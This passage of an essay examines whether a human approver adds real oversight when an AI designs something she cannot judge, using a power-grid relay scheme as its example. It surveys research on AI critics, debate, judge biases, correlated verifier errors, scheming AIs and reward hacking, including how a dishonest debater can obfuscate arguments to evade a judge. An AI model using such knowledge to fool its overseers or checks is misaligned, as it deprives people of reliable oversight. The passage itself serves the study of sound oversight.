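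Suppose the AI raises doubts about half of the 20 bad plans in the earlier example and 5% of the 980 good ones, and the approver rejects all of those plans. She approves 10 bad plans and 931 good ones, so only 1.1% of the plans she approves are bad. She does better than the approver who catches 30% of the bad plans by herself. But the company would get the same result from a rule that automatically rejected every plan the AI raised doubts about. The AI does all the filtering, so it has replaced the approver as the safeguard.

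The AI may be a good place for the safeguard, but the company then has to check the AI instead of the approver. Training the director to read reports more carefully would do little good. It would be more useful to plant faults in some relay schemes and count how often the AI raises them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a much larger handover, in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors and also make strategic decisions. It argues that for this to go well, the AIs must not be scheming against people, must be competent even at messy tasks that are hard to check, and must have good judgement in areas where they get little or no feedback. These requirements all apply to the AI, whereas Sterz and colleagues' four conditions describe the human overseer.

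The move is dangerous if nobody notices it. The company still has a signed form for every scheme, and its board may believe that the director would stop a bad scheme even if the AI had no doubts. The AI also can't raise doubts about a gap it hasn't noticed, such as its model leaving out the frost.

### Authority over ends

The director knows things that the AI may not, such as what the company is trying to achieve and what it would be unwilling to sacrifice. She can't tell whether the relay settings will work together, but she knows she doesn't want to cut off a hospital to save 30 houses. An honest report gives her the facts she needs to make that judgement.

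The proof that her approval adds nothing assumed that, given the report, she was as likely to approve a bad plan as a good one. That assumption fails when a plan is bad because the principal wouldn't want its results and the report describes those results, since she is then more likely to reject it. Suppose eight of the 20 bad plans would work as intended but do something the principal would object to, and the other 12 have technical faults. An approver who recognises six of the eight, and none of the 12, catches 30% of the bad plans without understanding how any of them work. Her approval is then worth as much as that of the independent approver in the earlier table, but it is still no evidence that a plan is free of technical faults.

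How well this works depends on how the AI describes the results. "The average power cut will be a third shorter" and "the valley will wait six hours" can both be true of the same scheme, but the director might approve it after reading the first and refuse it after reading the second. ARC's researcher discusses the related difficulty of getting an AI to make the world better by the user's eventual judgement instead of influencing her to judge it favourably. An honest AI wouldn't try to manipulate the director, but it has to choose which facts to put first, and any choice will influence her somewhat. The researcher thinks the most neglected part of ARC's programme is the question of what to align an AI to.

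The approver also has to be entitled to decide what the principal wants, or at least know what that is. The director can say whether the company would accept a longer power cut in the valley, but a night-shift engineer who approves a settings change may know no more about this than the AI does. People in the valley might reasonably object that the company shouldn't decide this alone.

Where the director does have this authority, she can refuse even a scheme she believes would work. She might decide that the region should accept slightly longer power cuts to keep a grid its own engineers can run by hand. The AI could tell her how much longer the cuts would be, but she would still make the choice.

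## When approving on trust is reasonable

People regularly approve things they can't judge. A patient signs the consent form for heart surgery without being able to tell a good surgical plan from a bad one. A mayor opens a bridge because engineers have certified it, and shareholders accept accounts because an auditor has signed them. Nobody expects the patient to get medical training first, and she would be much worse off if she refused every operation she didn't understand. If it is reasonable for her to trust a surgeon, it may also be reasonable for the grid director to trust an AI, but only if the AI has some equivalent of what makes surgeons trustworthy.

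### Why depending on experts can be rational

The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), thinks a patient can rationally believe her surgeon that an operation will help, even if she could never have gathered the evidence herself and wouldn't understand it if she saw it. It is enough that she has good reasons to believe the surgeon has good reasons, for instance because he trained for years and has examined her. If that weren't enough, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

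Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper.

Hardwig goes further and argues that a layperson can't rationally overrule someone she accepts as an expert. She can object, but only the expert can tell whether her objection is a good one. She may still refuse to defer if she suspects that the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. He says such suspicions matter less between experts, because they can test each other's arguments and will expose a biased colleague. The patient benefits from this without doing anything, since other surgeons can recognise a bad one, but nobody at the grid company can tell whether the AI that designed the relay scheme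 is a bad designer.

Hardwig also points out that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the director trusts her chief engineer, and he trusts the AI, her approval is no better founded than if she had asked the AI herself.

This is a good defence of trust, but the patient's protection comes from the people who trained, licensed and supervised the surgeon, not from the patient's approval.

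### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, most of which are harder to use when the expert is an AI: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

A layperson usually can't judge experts' arguments directly, but she may notice that one of two experts answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. Quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too, and from an AI they are almost no evidence at all. But an answer that misses the point can still warn the director, such as when an engineer asks how the old breakers behave in a hard frost and the AI gives figures for new ones.

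Agreement helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation to 90% of the patients who need it and 20% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of his recommendation is 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22. If a second surgeon with the same error rates examines the patient independently and agrees, the ratio falls to about 0.05. If the second surgeon just repeats what the first one said, it stays at 0.22. Goldman proves that the second opinion adds something only if

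P(second agrees | first recommends, operation needed) > P(second agrees | first recommends, operation not needed)

If the second surgeon agrees with the first surgeon 40% of the time whether or not the patient needs the operation, his agreement is no evidence that the patient needs it, even though he often disagrees. Ten copies of one AI may well share the same gaps, so the director shouldn't count their agreement as ten separate opinions.

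Credentials are also a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what the experts consider essential. The nearest equivalent for an AI is its score on a standard test. A medical exam covers only a small part of a doctor's work, but examiners can infer much of the rest from long experience with people who passed. They have no such experience with AI. As the *TASTE* results showed, a high score on general tests doesn't guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

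Sincere opinions can still be biased. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An honest AI earns no fee, but the company selling it decides how to train it and which test results to publish. The director should therefore ask who ran the tests. She would find it harder to detect a bias shared by a whole field, such as a mistake in the textbooks every model learned from.

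Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a layperson can often check a prediction later even if she can't judge it when an expert makes it. Only someone with specialist knowledge can say today whether people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, the director will know whether the lights stayed on even though she can't judge the relay settings.

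### Nurses and a doctor on the telephone

Trust can fail badly when the person giving it has no good evidence about the expert. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. The nurses had never met Dr Smith, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules barred them from accepting such orders by telephone. Even so, 21 of the 22 set out to give the drug, actually a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them.

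In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried a version closer to everyday hospital work, with very different results:

| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never heard of | Used the name of a real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar | Valium, which they knew well |
| Advice from colleagues | Would have delayed an urgent order | Freely available |
| Nurses prepared to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

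If nurses carry out nearly all correct orders, they were about 95% as likely to carry out a wrong order as a correct one in Hofling's study (a likelihood ratio of 0.95), and about 11% as likely in Rank and Jacobson's (0.11). The samples were small, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large.

The actual explanation is less clear, because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, credits the chance to discuss the order with colleagues. That may have helped, but it is not always enough. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation in which a senior doctor gave 48 resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 of the teams followed it even though their members had colleagues beside them.

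Knowing the drug probably mattered, because a nurse who knows Valium can see for herself that the dose is dangerous and doesn't have to approve on trust. About half of the nurses who obeyed Dr Smith hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They deferred to an expert, as Hardwig recommends, but without the good reasons he requires for believing that the expert is one, since they had only heard a stranger's voice. The label also showed that the dose was too high, and reading it required no medical knowledge.

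The study also gives reason to doubt approvers' own assurances. Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is rough, because these were different people in another hospital and they were not on the phone with an impatient doctor. But if a company asks its approvers whether they would challenge an AI, they will probably say yes.

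### How company boards rely on experts

Some institutions expect people to approve things they don't fully understand, and have rules for doing it. A company's directors may vote on a merger without being able to value the company. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs companies incorporated in that state, a director is "fully protected" when she relies in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees. The same protection applies when she relies on outside experts, if she reasonably believes the matter is within their competence and if the company chose them "with reasonable care". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important requirement and the trickiest.

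The best-known case about the limits of this protection is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, head of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share. He then called a board meeting at a day's notice and described the deal in a 20-minute talk. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. According to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law review comment, the directors relied solely on Van Gorkom's account and approved the sale after two hours.

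Van Gorkom had proposed the $55 price himself and didn't tell the board. He had based it on how much a buyer could afford to borrow against Trans Union's future income, rather than on the company's value. The price looked generous because it was about 48% above the stock's last closing price. The court ruled that the directors had not made an informed decision and were not entitled to rely on the talk.

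None of the directors was an investment banker, and the court did not expect them to be. They could have asked Van Gorkom how he arrived at $55, and they would have learned from his answer that nobody had valued the company. The grid director can ask the AI similar questions without understanding the settings, such as what it tested them against and whether anyone has measured how fast the older breakers open in a frost.

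The case makes directors' liability look stricter than it is. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)* describes it as the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for lack of care. The cost of insuring directors rose sharply after the ruling, so the state legislature let companies exempt their directors from such damages. Most companies now do, and a court today would be unlikely to hold directors liable on the same facts.

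Delaware's protection for directors also fits AI awkwardly. It covers reliance on an officer, an employee or some "other person", and an AI is presumably none of these. An officer who presents the AI's report to the board does count, though, so a director might be protected for trusting an officer who understands the plan no better than she does.

### What patients understand when they consent

A surgeon needs a patient's consent because it is the patient's body, and she is entitled to decide whether the likely benefit is worth the risk. She doesn't need to be able to spot a bad surgical plan, because hospitals rely on licensing boards, colleagues and reviews of deaths for that.

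Patients often don't understand even the part that is up to them. In a 2009 review, *Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?*, Falagas and colleagues found that patients adequately understood what they had been told about surgery overall in only 6 of 21 studies, and the risks in 5 of 14. Many of these patients probably made a sensible choice anyway, because they had a good surgeon. But a hospital would be making a serious mistake if it treated their signatures as evidence that the operations were safe, and a grid company can easily make the same mistake with its director's signature.

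### What an AI has in place of a licence

Trust in a surgeon rests on several supports, and an AI has only some of them:

| What supports trust | A surgeon | The AI that designed the relay scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Record on similar cases | Hundreds of operations, often with known results | Possibly thousands of simulated faults, but few schemes in service |
| Rivals who can judge the work | Other surgeons | No person at the company |
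| Liability | Can lose money, reputation and licence | None itself, though its developer may have to pay |
| Shared human reasoning | Colleagues can often guess what a surgeon will find difficult | Engineers have little idea which cases it will get wrong |

An honest AI will tell the truth without the threat of a lawsuit, but liability also gives people a reason to check their work. A developer that would have to pay for a blackout has more reason to test its AI thoroughly. In *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, fear of legal trouble led nurses to double-check doctors' orders, often in pairs. But it also gave them a reason to hide their mistakes, and on busy wards they sometimes skipped the checks anyway.

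People rely on shared reasoning so often that it is easy to overlook. A patient who learns that her surgeon has repaired hundreds of heart valves also assumes, reasonably, that a trained person like him can recognise heavy bleeding and will call for help if something looks strange. An AI, however, might design excellent settings for 4,000 relays and then mishandle a case that any engineer would find easy. The director can therefore infer less from the AI's good record about what else it can do than the patient can from the surgeon's.

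### What a good record can prove

An AI's record can still be much better evidence than any surgeon's. A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year would need 50 years to complete 10,000. At one second per simulation, the grid company could run the AI's scheme on 10,000 recorded faults in under three hours. The company can also repeat a test exactly or with one detail changed, and plant errors to see whether the AI reports them. A surgeon's record may look good because he turns away the sickest patients. The company can avoid this bias by choosing the AI's cases at random, though it should use faults that were not in the AI's training data.

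The size of the record limits what the company can conclude from it. Suppose the AI has handled 300 cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^300. If p is 1%, that chance is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. An AI with a failure rate of 0.5% would have a perfect record after 300 cases about 22% of the time.

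The rule of three, used earlier for planted errors, is a shortcut for this calculation. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With one failure in 300 cases, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Whether a limit of 1% is good enough depends on what a failure costs. In the earlier relay example, approval paid off on average if fewer than one scheme in 51 was bad. To be 95% confident of that from the record alone, the director would need to see about 150 of the AI's schemes in a row turn out well. For a routine change that costs €50,000 when it goes wrong and saves €10,000 when it doesn't, she would need only about 17 successes in a row.

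These have to be cases in which somebody has found out whether the AI was right. A bad scheme can easily run for ten years without a blackout, so 150 schemes that have caused no trouble yet are much weaker evidence than 150 correct answers. The record also comes from one version of the AI. If the developer replaces the model, the company has to decide how much of the old record still applies, and the safest way to do that is to test the new model on the same cases.

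### Why ordinary cases say little about rare ones

A limit on the overall failure rate can hide total failure on the cases that matter most. Suppose one grid fault in 1,000 happens during an extreme ice storm, and the AI's scheme fails in all of these but works in every other case. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of handling 300 randomly chosen faults without failing. Even a flawless record on those 300 faults would leave the director knowing almost nothing about how the scheme performs in ice storms.

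The company would need about 300 ice storms to show with the same confidence that the scheme fails in fewer than 1% of them. If the region has one every three years, that would take about 900 years. The company could simulate the storms instead, but the results would depend on a network model that may leave out the frost.

Surgeons also face rare cases, and their records cover these no better than an AI's does. Part of the patient's protection is that a surgeon may recognise a case as unusual and ask a colleague who has seen one before. An honest AI could also report that a storm is outside its experience, if it notices. But if an event is new to everyone, no record covers it and no colleague has seen one like it.

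Copies of an AI also fail together. A surgeon who misunderstands a rare condition harms a few patients before someone notices, but if 40 grid companies use the same AI and it mishandles ice storms, one storm could black out several regions at once. Because the companies all use the same AI, its good record at each one is not an independent reason to trust it.

### Keeping the ability to evaluate the AI

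Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give an AI with a good record. One view is that its judgement should replace the user's own reasons, as a patient might stop second-guessing a good doctor. Benjamin Lange argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that people should instead weigh the AI's judgement together with everything else they know, partly so that they keep their skills. This can reduce accuracy, as in the earlier example of the doctor and the more accurate AI. For the grid director, the two views are nearly equivalent on the relay settings, because she has no reasons of her own to weigh. They differ for her engineers, who may know something about the older breakers that the AI doesn't.

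Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that trust in powerful experts has always depended on overseers who could evaluate them independently. Central banks are the main example of this working. Most legislators couldn't set interest rates, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's officials and replace its leaders. These checks also compensate for each other, so if a bank explains its decisions poorly, legislators can still question its governor or appoint a new one.

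Rost calls the underlying condition "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. If an AI is so far ahead of its overseers that they can't assess its performance, they can't follow its explanations, judge its answers or know when to replace it. Its track record also becomes hard to use, because the AI changes the world it acts in and nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It may also understand the measures of success better than the people who chose them.

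Rost considers the objection that this result is built in, since the tests come from democratic theory and the AI is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because they give varied results for existing institutions. That answers only part of the objection. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail almost by definition. The argument doesn't show that any particular AI has reached that point. It also concerns a superintelligent AI with authority to govern, whereas the grid director's AI only makes recommendations, which she can refuse.

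The argument is still useful because it raises the question of whether the company could find out that its trust was misplaced. It could for everyday faults, because the region has hundreds of them a year and anyone can count the customers who lost power and compare the figure with the old scheme's. But it couldn't find out in time whether the new scheme would fail in a once-in-a-generation storm.

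Rost suggests restricting a superintelligent AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. The director could similarly approve the new scheme only for ordinary conditions and have the relays return to their old settings when forecasters expect severe ice. She would give up whatever advantage the new scheme has in such a storm, and her engineers would have to test the switch between the two. But they understand the old settings and have seen them work in bad winters.

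## Having another AI check the output

The grid company's engineers can't find faults in the new scheme by reading it, but a second AI might. It could go through all 4,000 relay settings in minutes and compare them with maintenance records that nobody has opened for years. The added safety depends on whether the director, who approves the scheme, can judge what the second AI tells her and whether it overlooks the same things as the first.

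Suppose the scheme has one flaw. When a short circuit occurs on one line, the nearest relay needs 0.10 seconds to detect it, and its breaker needs another 0.10 seconds to open. A backup relay farther away waits 0.30 seconds and acts only if current is still flowing to the fault. But the breaker is an old model that takes 0.25 seconds to open in a hard frost. The current then flows for 0.35 seconds, the backup relay acts too, and a town loses power instead of one street.

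### A critic that points to specific flaws

The simplest method is to ask an AI critic for specific flaws in the scheme, with evidence for each. Here the critic might report that this breaker takes 0.25 seconds to open at −25°C, according to the manufacturer's test sheet, and that the backup relay waits only 0.30 seconds. An engineer who would probably never have picked out this breaker herself can check the sheet, add 0.10 to 0.25, and see that the total is more than 0.30.

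OpenAI trained AI critics to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that the critics caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review code, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to throw out false alarms.

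False alarms can be a bigger problem than missed bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on matched pairs of chip designs. One design in each pair had a bug confirmed by simulation. The reviewers rarely missed the bug but often rejected the correct design. On the hardest pairs, the best reviewer judged both designs correctly only 77% of the time. If a critic lists 300 flaws in the relay scheme and only three are real, the engineers may stop reading before they reach the item about the breaker.

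### Two AIs debating before a judge

The critic may be wrong, or the designer may have a good answer to the criticism. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which is right. An honest AI can argue either side, as a lawyer does, if everyone knows that the side was assigned.

In the relay example, the designer might reply that the breaker has a heater, so it never gets cold enough to slow down. The critic answers that a crew disconnected the heater in 2019, and the designer answers that another crew reconnected it. The director can now settle the dispute by sending someone to see whether the heater works, without having to understand the other 3,999 relays.

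Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AIs in 2018 and proved that, in theory, it allows a limited judge to decide much harder questions than she could alone. Suppose she wants to know whether White can force a win within 40 moves from a given chess position. To check herself, she would have to consider every possible reply to every move. But if two perfect players play from that position, she only has to see whether White wins within 40 moves. A debate between two AIs can work the same way if each always finds the best reply.

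In complexity theory, a judge who can check only short pieces of evidence can settle questions in NP. With two perfect debaters, she can settle every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

### Splitting a question into parts

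Debates of this kind divide a question until a person can judge what remains. The director can't judge the claim that no backup relay in the network acts too early. But the designer can split it into two claims, one for each half of the network, and the critic can say which half contains the fault. They then split that half the same way. After 12 divisions, only one of the 4,000 relays is left, and an engineer can check it by adding two numbers.

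This is quick because the critic knows where the fault is, and the method can fail if it doesn't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent can't find the false one, even if both know there is one. The problem also arose in earlier debate experiments.

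An honest AI could create the same difficulty by accident. Suppose the designer gives a 10,000-step argument that the grid will survive a once-in-a-generation storm. The critic might have good reason to think one step is wrong but be unable to say which. The director would then have a general warning but no specific step to check.

In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, acts as the critic. It gives each smaller claim a probability but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't point to a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

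For example, even if the estimator doesn't know about the frost problem, it might give only a 70% probability that the old breaker opens in time, because nobody has tested the breaker in the cold. The designer would need evidence to defend a higher figure, such as a measurement from a cold chamber. If it has none, the director learns that the evidence is missing, even though neither AI has found a fault.

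Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without doing much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 4,000 independent steps, all of which must be right. The conclusion is 96% likely if each step is 99.999% likely to be right, but only 1.8% likely if each step is 99.9% likely. Hardly anyone could tell these two cases apart from a single step, so the method rejects such arguments even when they are correct. An argument that rests on many overlapping tests is more stable because it doesn't depend much on any one of them.

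The paper itself illustrates how hard long arguments are to check. Its main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the present authors found and fixed. The theorem also assumes that people answer the final small questions correctly, and only experiments can test that assumption.

### How well people judge AI debates

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judges didn't have. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged questions about a story that only the debaters had read. They got 84% right after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after questioning one human adviser. AI debaters brought no such gain at the time, but in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges got 88% right with AI debaters, compared with 60% without help. Zachary Kenton and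 colleagues (2024) found mixed results with AI judges when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. The grid director's case is closer to those experiments, because she can see the scheme too.

The best recent test with people and a fairly current AI is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which collected 507 judgements from non-experts on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Some participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time. About half of all participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

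The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a judge's final choice, false over true:

| Method | Correct before | Correct after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.05 |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.74 |
| Debate, then a group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% | 0.61 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.60 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.53 |

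Debate clearly improved people's answers, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time on a two-way choice is still a poor safeguard. The comparison with the single AI is also weaker than it looks, because the debate group started lower and the final difference of nine percentage points between two groups of fewer than 100 people could easily be chance. Discussion added nothing to what the groups had learned from the debate, so a company with several approvers should probably have them vote separately.

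An approver also has to do better than someone who simply accepts the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and told them the AI was usually right. The AI alone scored 75%, while people who could question it scored 71%. The half of participants who first read the AI's arguments for both answers did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall. This might still be a worthwhile tradeoff for the grid company, since wrongly approving a relay scheme is far worse than wrongly rejecting one. The experiment used GPT models that are now very old.

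Judges also respond to things unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. Changing how one side presented its case shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Judges were correct 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is a reason to end a debate with something a person can go and look at, like the heater.

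### AI judges and the value of one good critique

Companies can also use a weaker AI as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems with known answers. A strong AI proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when it saw only the proposer's defence.

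In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also relied on the critic too readily. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. This looks much like automation bias in people.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. More elaborate arrangements can do worse. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) took 44 economics papers and asked their authors to rank three AI reports on their own work. The authors preferred a report written by one AI in a single pass to reports from two debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. A company could therefore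 start with one good critic and add a debate only where the designer disputes the criticism.

How developers train the critic matters too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one AI both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. Training with a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer than training without one. But in early trials the critic learned to write long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge gave too much weight to length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also limits what a critic can explain.

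### What a second checker adds

Suppose one checker misses 11% of errors, as Anthropic's classifier did with planted commands. The company adds a second that also misses 11%, and rejects anything that either of them objects to. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.11 × 0.11 of the time, or 1.2%. If they miss the same errors, the second checker catches nothing new and 11% still get through. For anything in between, the share that both miss is

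m₁m₂ + r × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Missed out of 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 0.2 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 61 |
| 0.8 | 9.0% | 90 |
| 1 | 11% | 110 |

If two checkers each wrongly reject 10% of good outputs, independently of each other, then requiring both to pass an output rejects 19% of good ones. This changes the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is the chance that a bad output passes divided by the chance that a good one does. For one checker, the ratio is 0.11 / 0.90, or 0.12. For two checkers with independent misses, it falls to 0.0121 / 0.81, or 0.015. But if both miss the same errors while their false rejections remain independent, it is 0.11 / 0.81, or 0.14, so a pass from both is slightly weaker evidence that the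 output is good than a pass from one.

Adding checkers helps only with errors that at least one of them can detect. Suppose no checker of a certain kind can detect 5% of errors, and each checker misses 11% in total, with its misses among the detectable errors independent of the other checkers' misses. Two checkers together miss 5.4% and three miss 5.02%, but no number of them can get below 5%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) develops a more general model with the same kind of limit.

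### Why AIs make the same mistakes

AI models train on much of the same text, so they can all learn a misleading rule of thumb that appears in many textbooks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to six of 198 difficult science questions. The paper counts four of the six as real shared errors, each of which came from a common convention or assumption, such as the usual way to report a quantity of heat.

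Several larger comparisons also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. These results don't show how often two models are wrong on the same question, which the arithmetic above requires. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

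Newer models' mistakes may overlap less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made when checking other AIs' work. On average, the errors of any two models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. If this means the share of a pair's combined errors that both models made, two such checkers that each missed 11% would both miss about 3–4%, compared with about 1.2% if their errors were independent.

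A model is a particularly poor judge of its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes how AI checkers miss errors by repeating the flawed reasoning and accepting it, or by filling a gap in the proof themselves without mentioning it.

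Buying the second AI from another company therefore helps somewhat, but giving it different evidence may help more. If both AIs work from a network model that leaves out frost, both will probably miss the slow breaker, even if different companies built them. A copy of the first AI might find it after reading the manufacturer's test sheet. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly recommends checking code against a human-written specification, because an AI reviewer may share the AI author's misunderstandings.

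### Who checks the checker

The company can test the critic with planted errors, as it would test a person. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) proposes a randomised trial in which some people look for planted flaws alone and others use an AI assistant. Leike warns that an AI might recognise the sort of flaw another AI would plant, and the trial would then overstate how well the assistant finds natural flaws.

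The company shouldn't leave this test to a third AI without known answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Someone has to supply answers that don't come from an AI, such as measurements of real breakers.

Even a good critic may raise objections that are too hard to follow. The frost objection is a simple sum, but an objection about the whole network might depend on a simulation with 50,000 lines of code. The director would then need another AI to check the simulation, and perhaps another to check that one. Leike describes a similar series of steps, in which each AI helps people evaluate the next, and says the difficult part is knowing when to trust the assistant. An undetected error at one step can affect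 every later step.

Leike hopes that AIs will eventually do all the intellectual work of evaluation, leaving people to express their preferences. The director could decide, for instance, that no scheme may cut off a hospital to save houses, and that the designer must test every breaker older than 30 years in the cold. The critic would then look for violations of her rules. The director could also settle narrow disputes of fact, such as whether the heater works.

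If the AI critic finds nothing wrong, the approver has no dispute to settle. She can confirm a flaw the critic shows her, but she can't confirm that it found every flaw. A clean report is still good evidence if the critic has caught nearly all the errors planted to test it and works from different evidence than the designer. But if she relies entirely on that report, her approval adds nothing to it on the technical question.

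## What to change when no one can judge the output

Suppose the AI critic finds nothing wrong, the engineers still can't follow the relay scheme, and the board wants an answer. The director can change what she approves, since rereading the scheme won't help. She can refuse it, ask for a simpler one, or try it on a small part of the network. A company that faces many such decisions can limit how many enter review. If she goes ahead without a working check, she can say so on the form.

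### Refusing, or asking for something simpler

Refusing is attractive when the old scheme works and a bad new one could black out a region. The director can refuse without understanding the new settings, and her engineers stay in practice with the old ones. But the company gives up whatever the new scheme would have saved and never learns whether it was good. Refusing also becomes a worse choice if the old scheme works less well over time, for instance because new wind farms change how current flows through the network.

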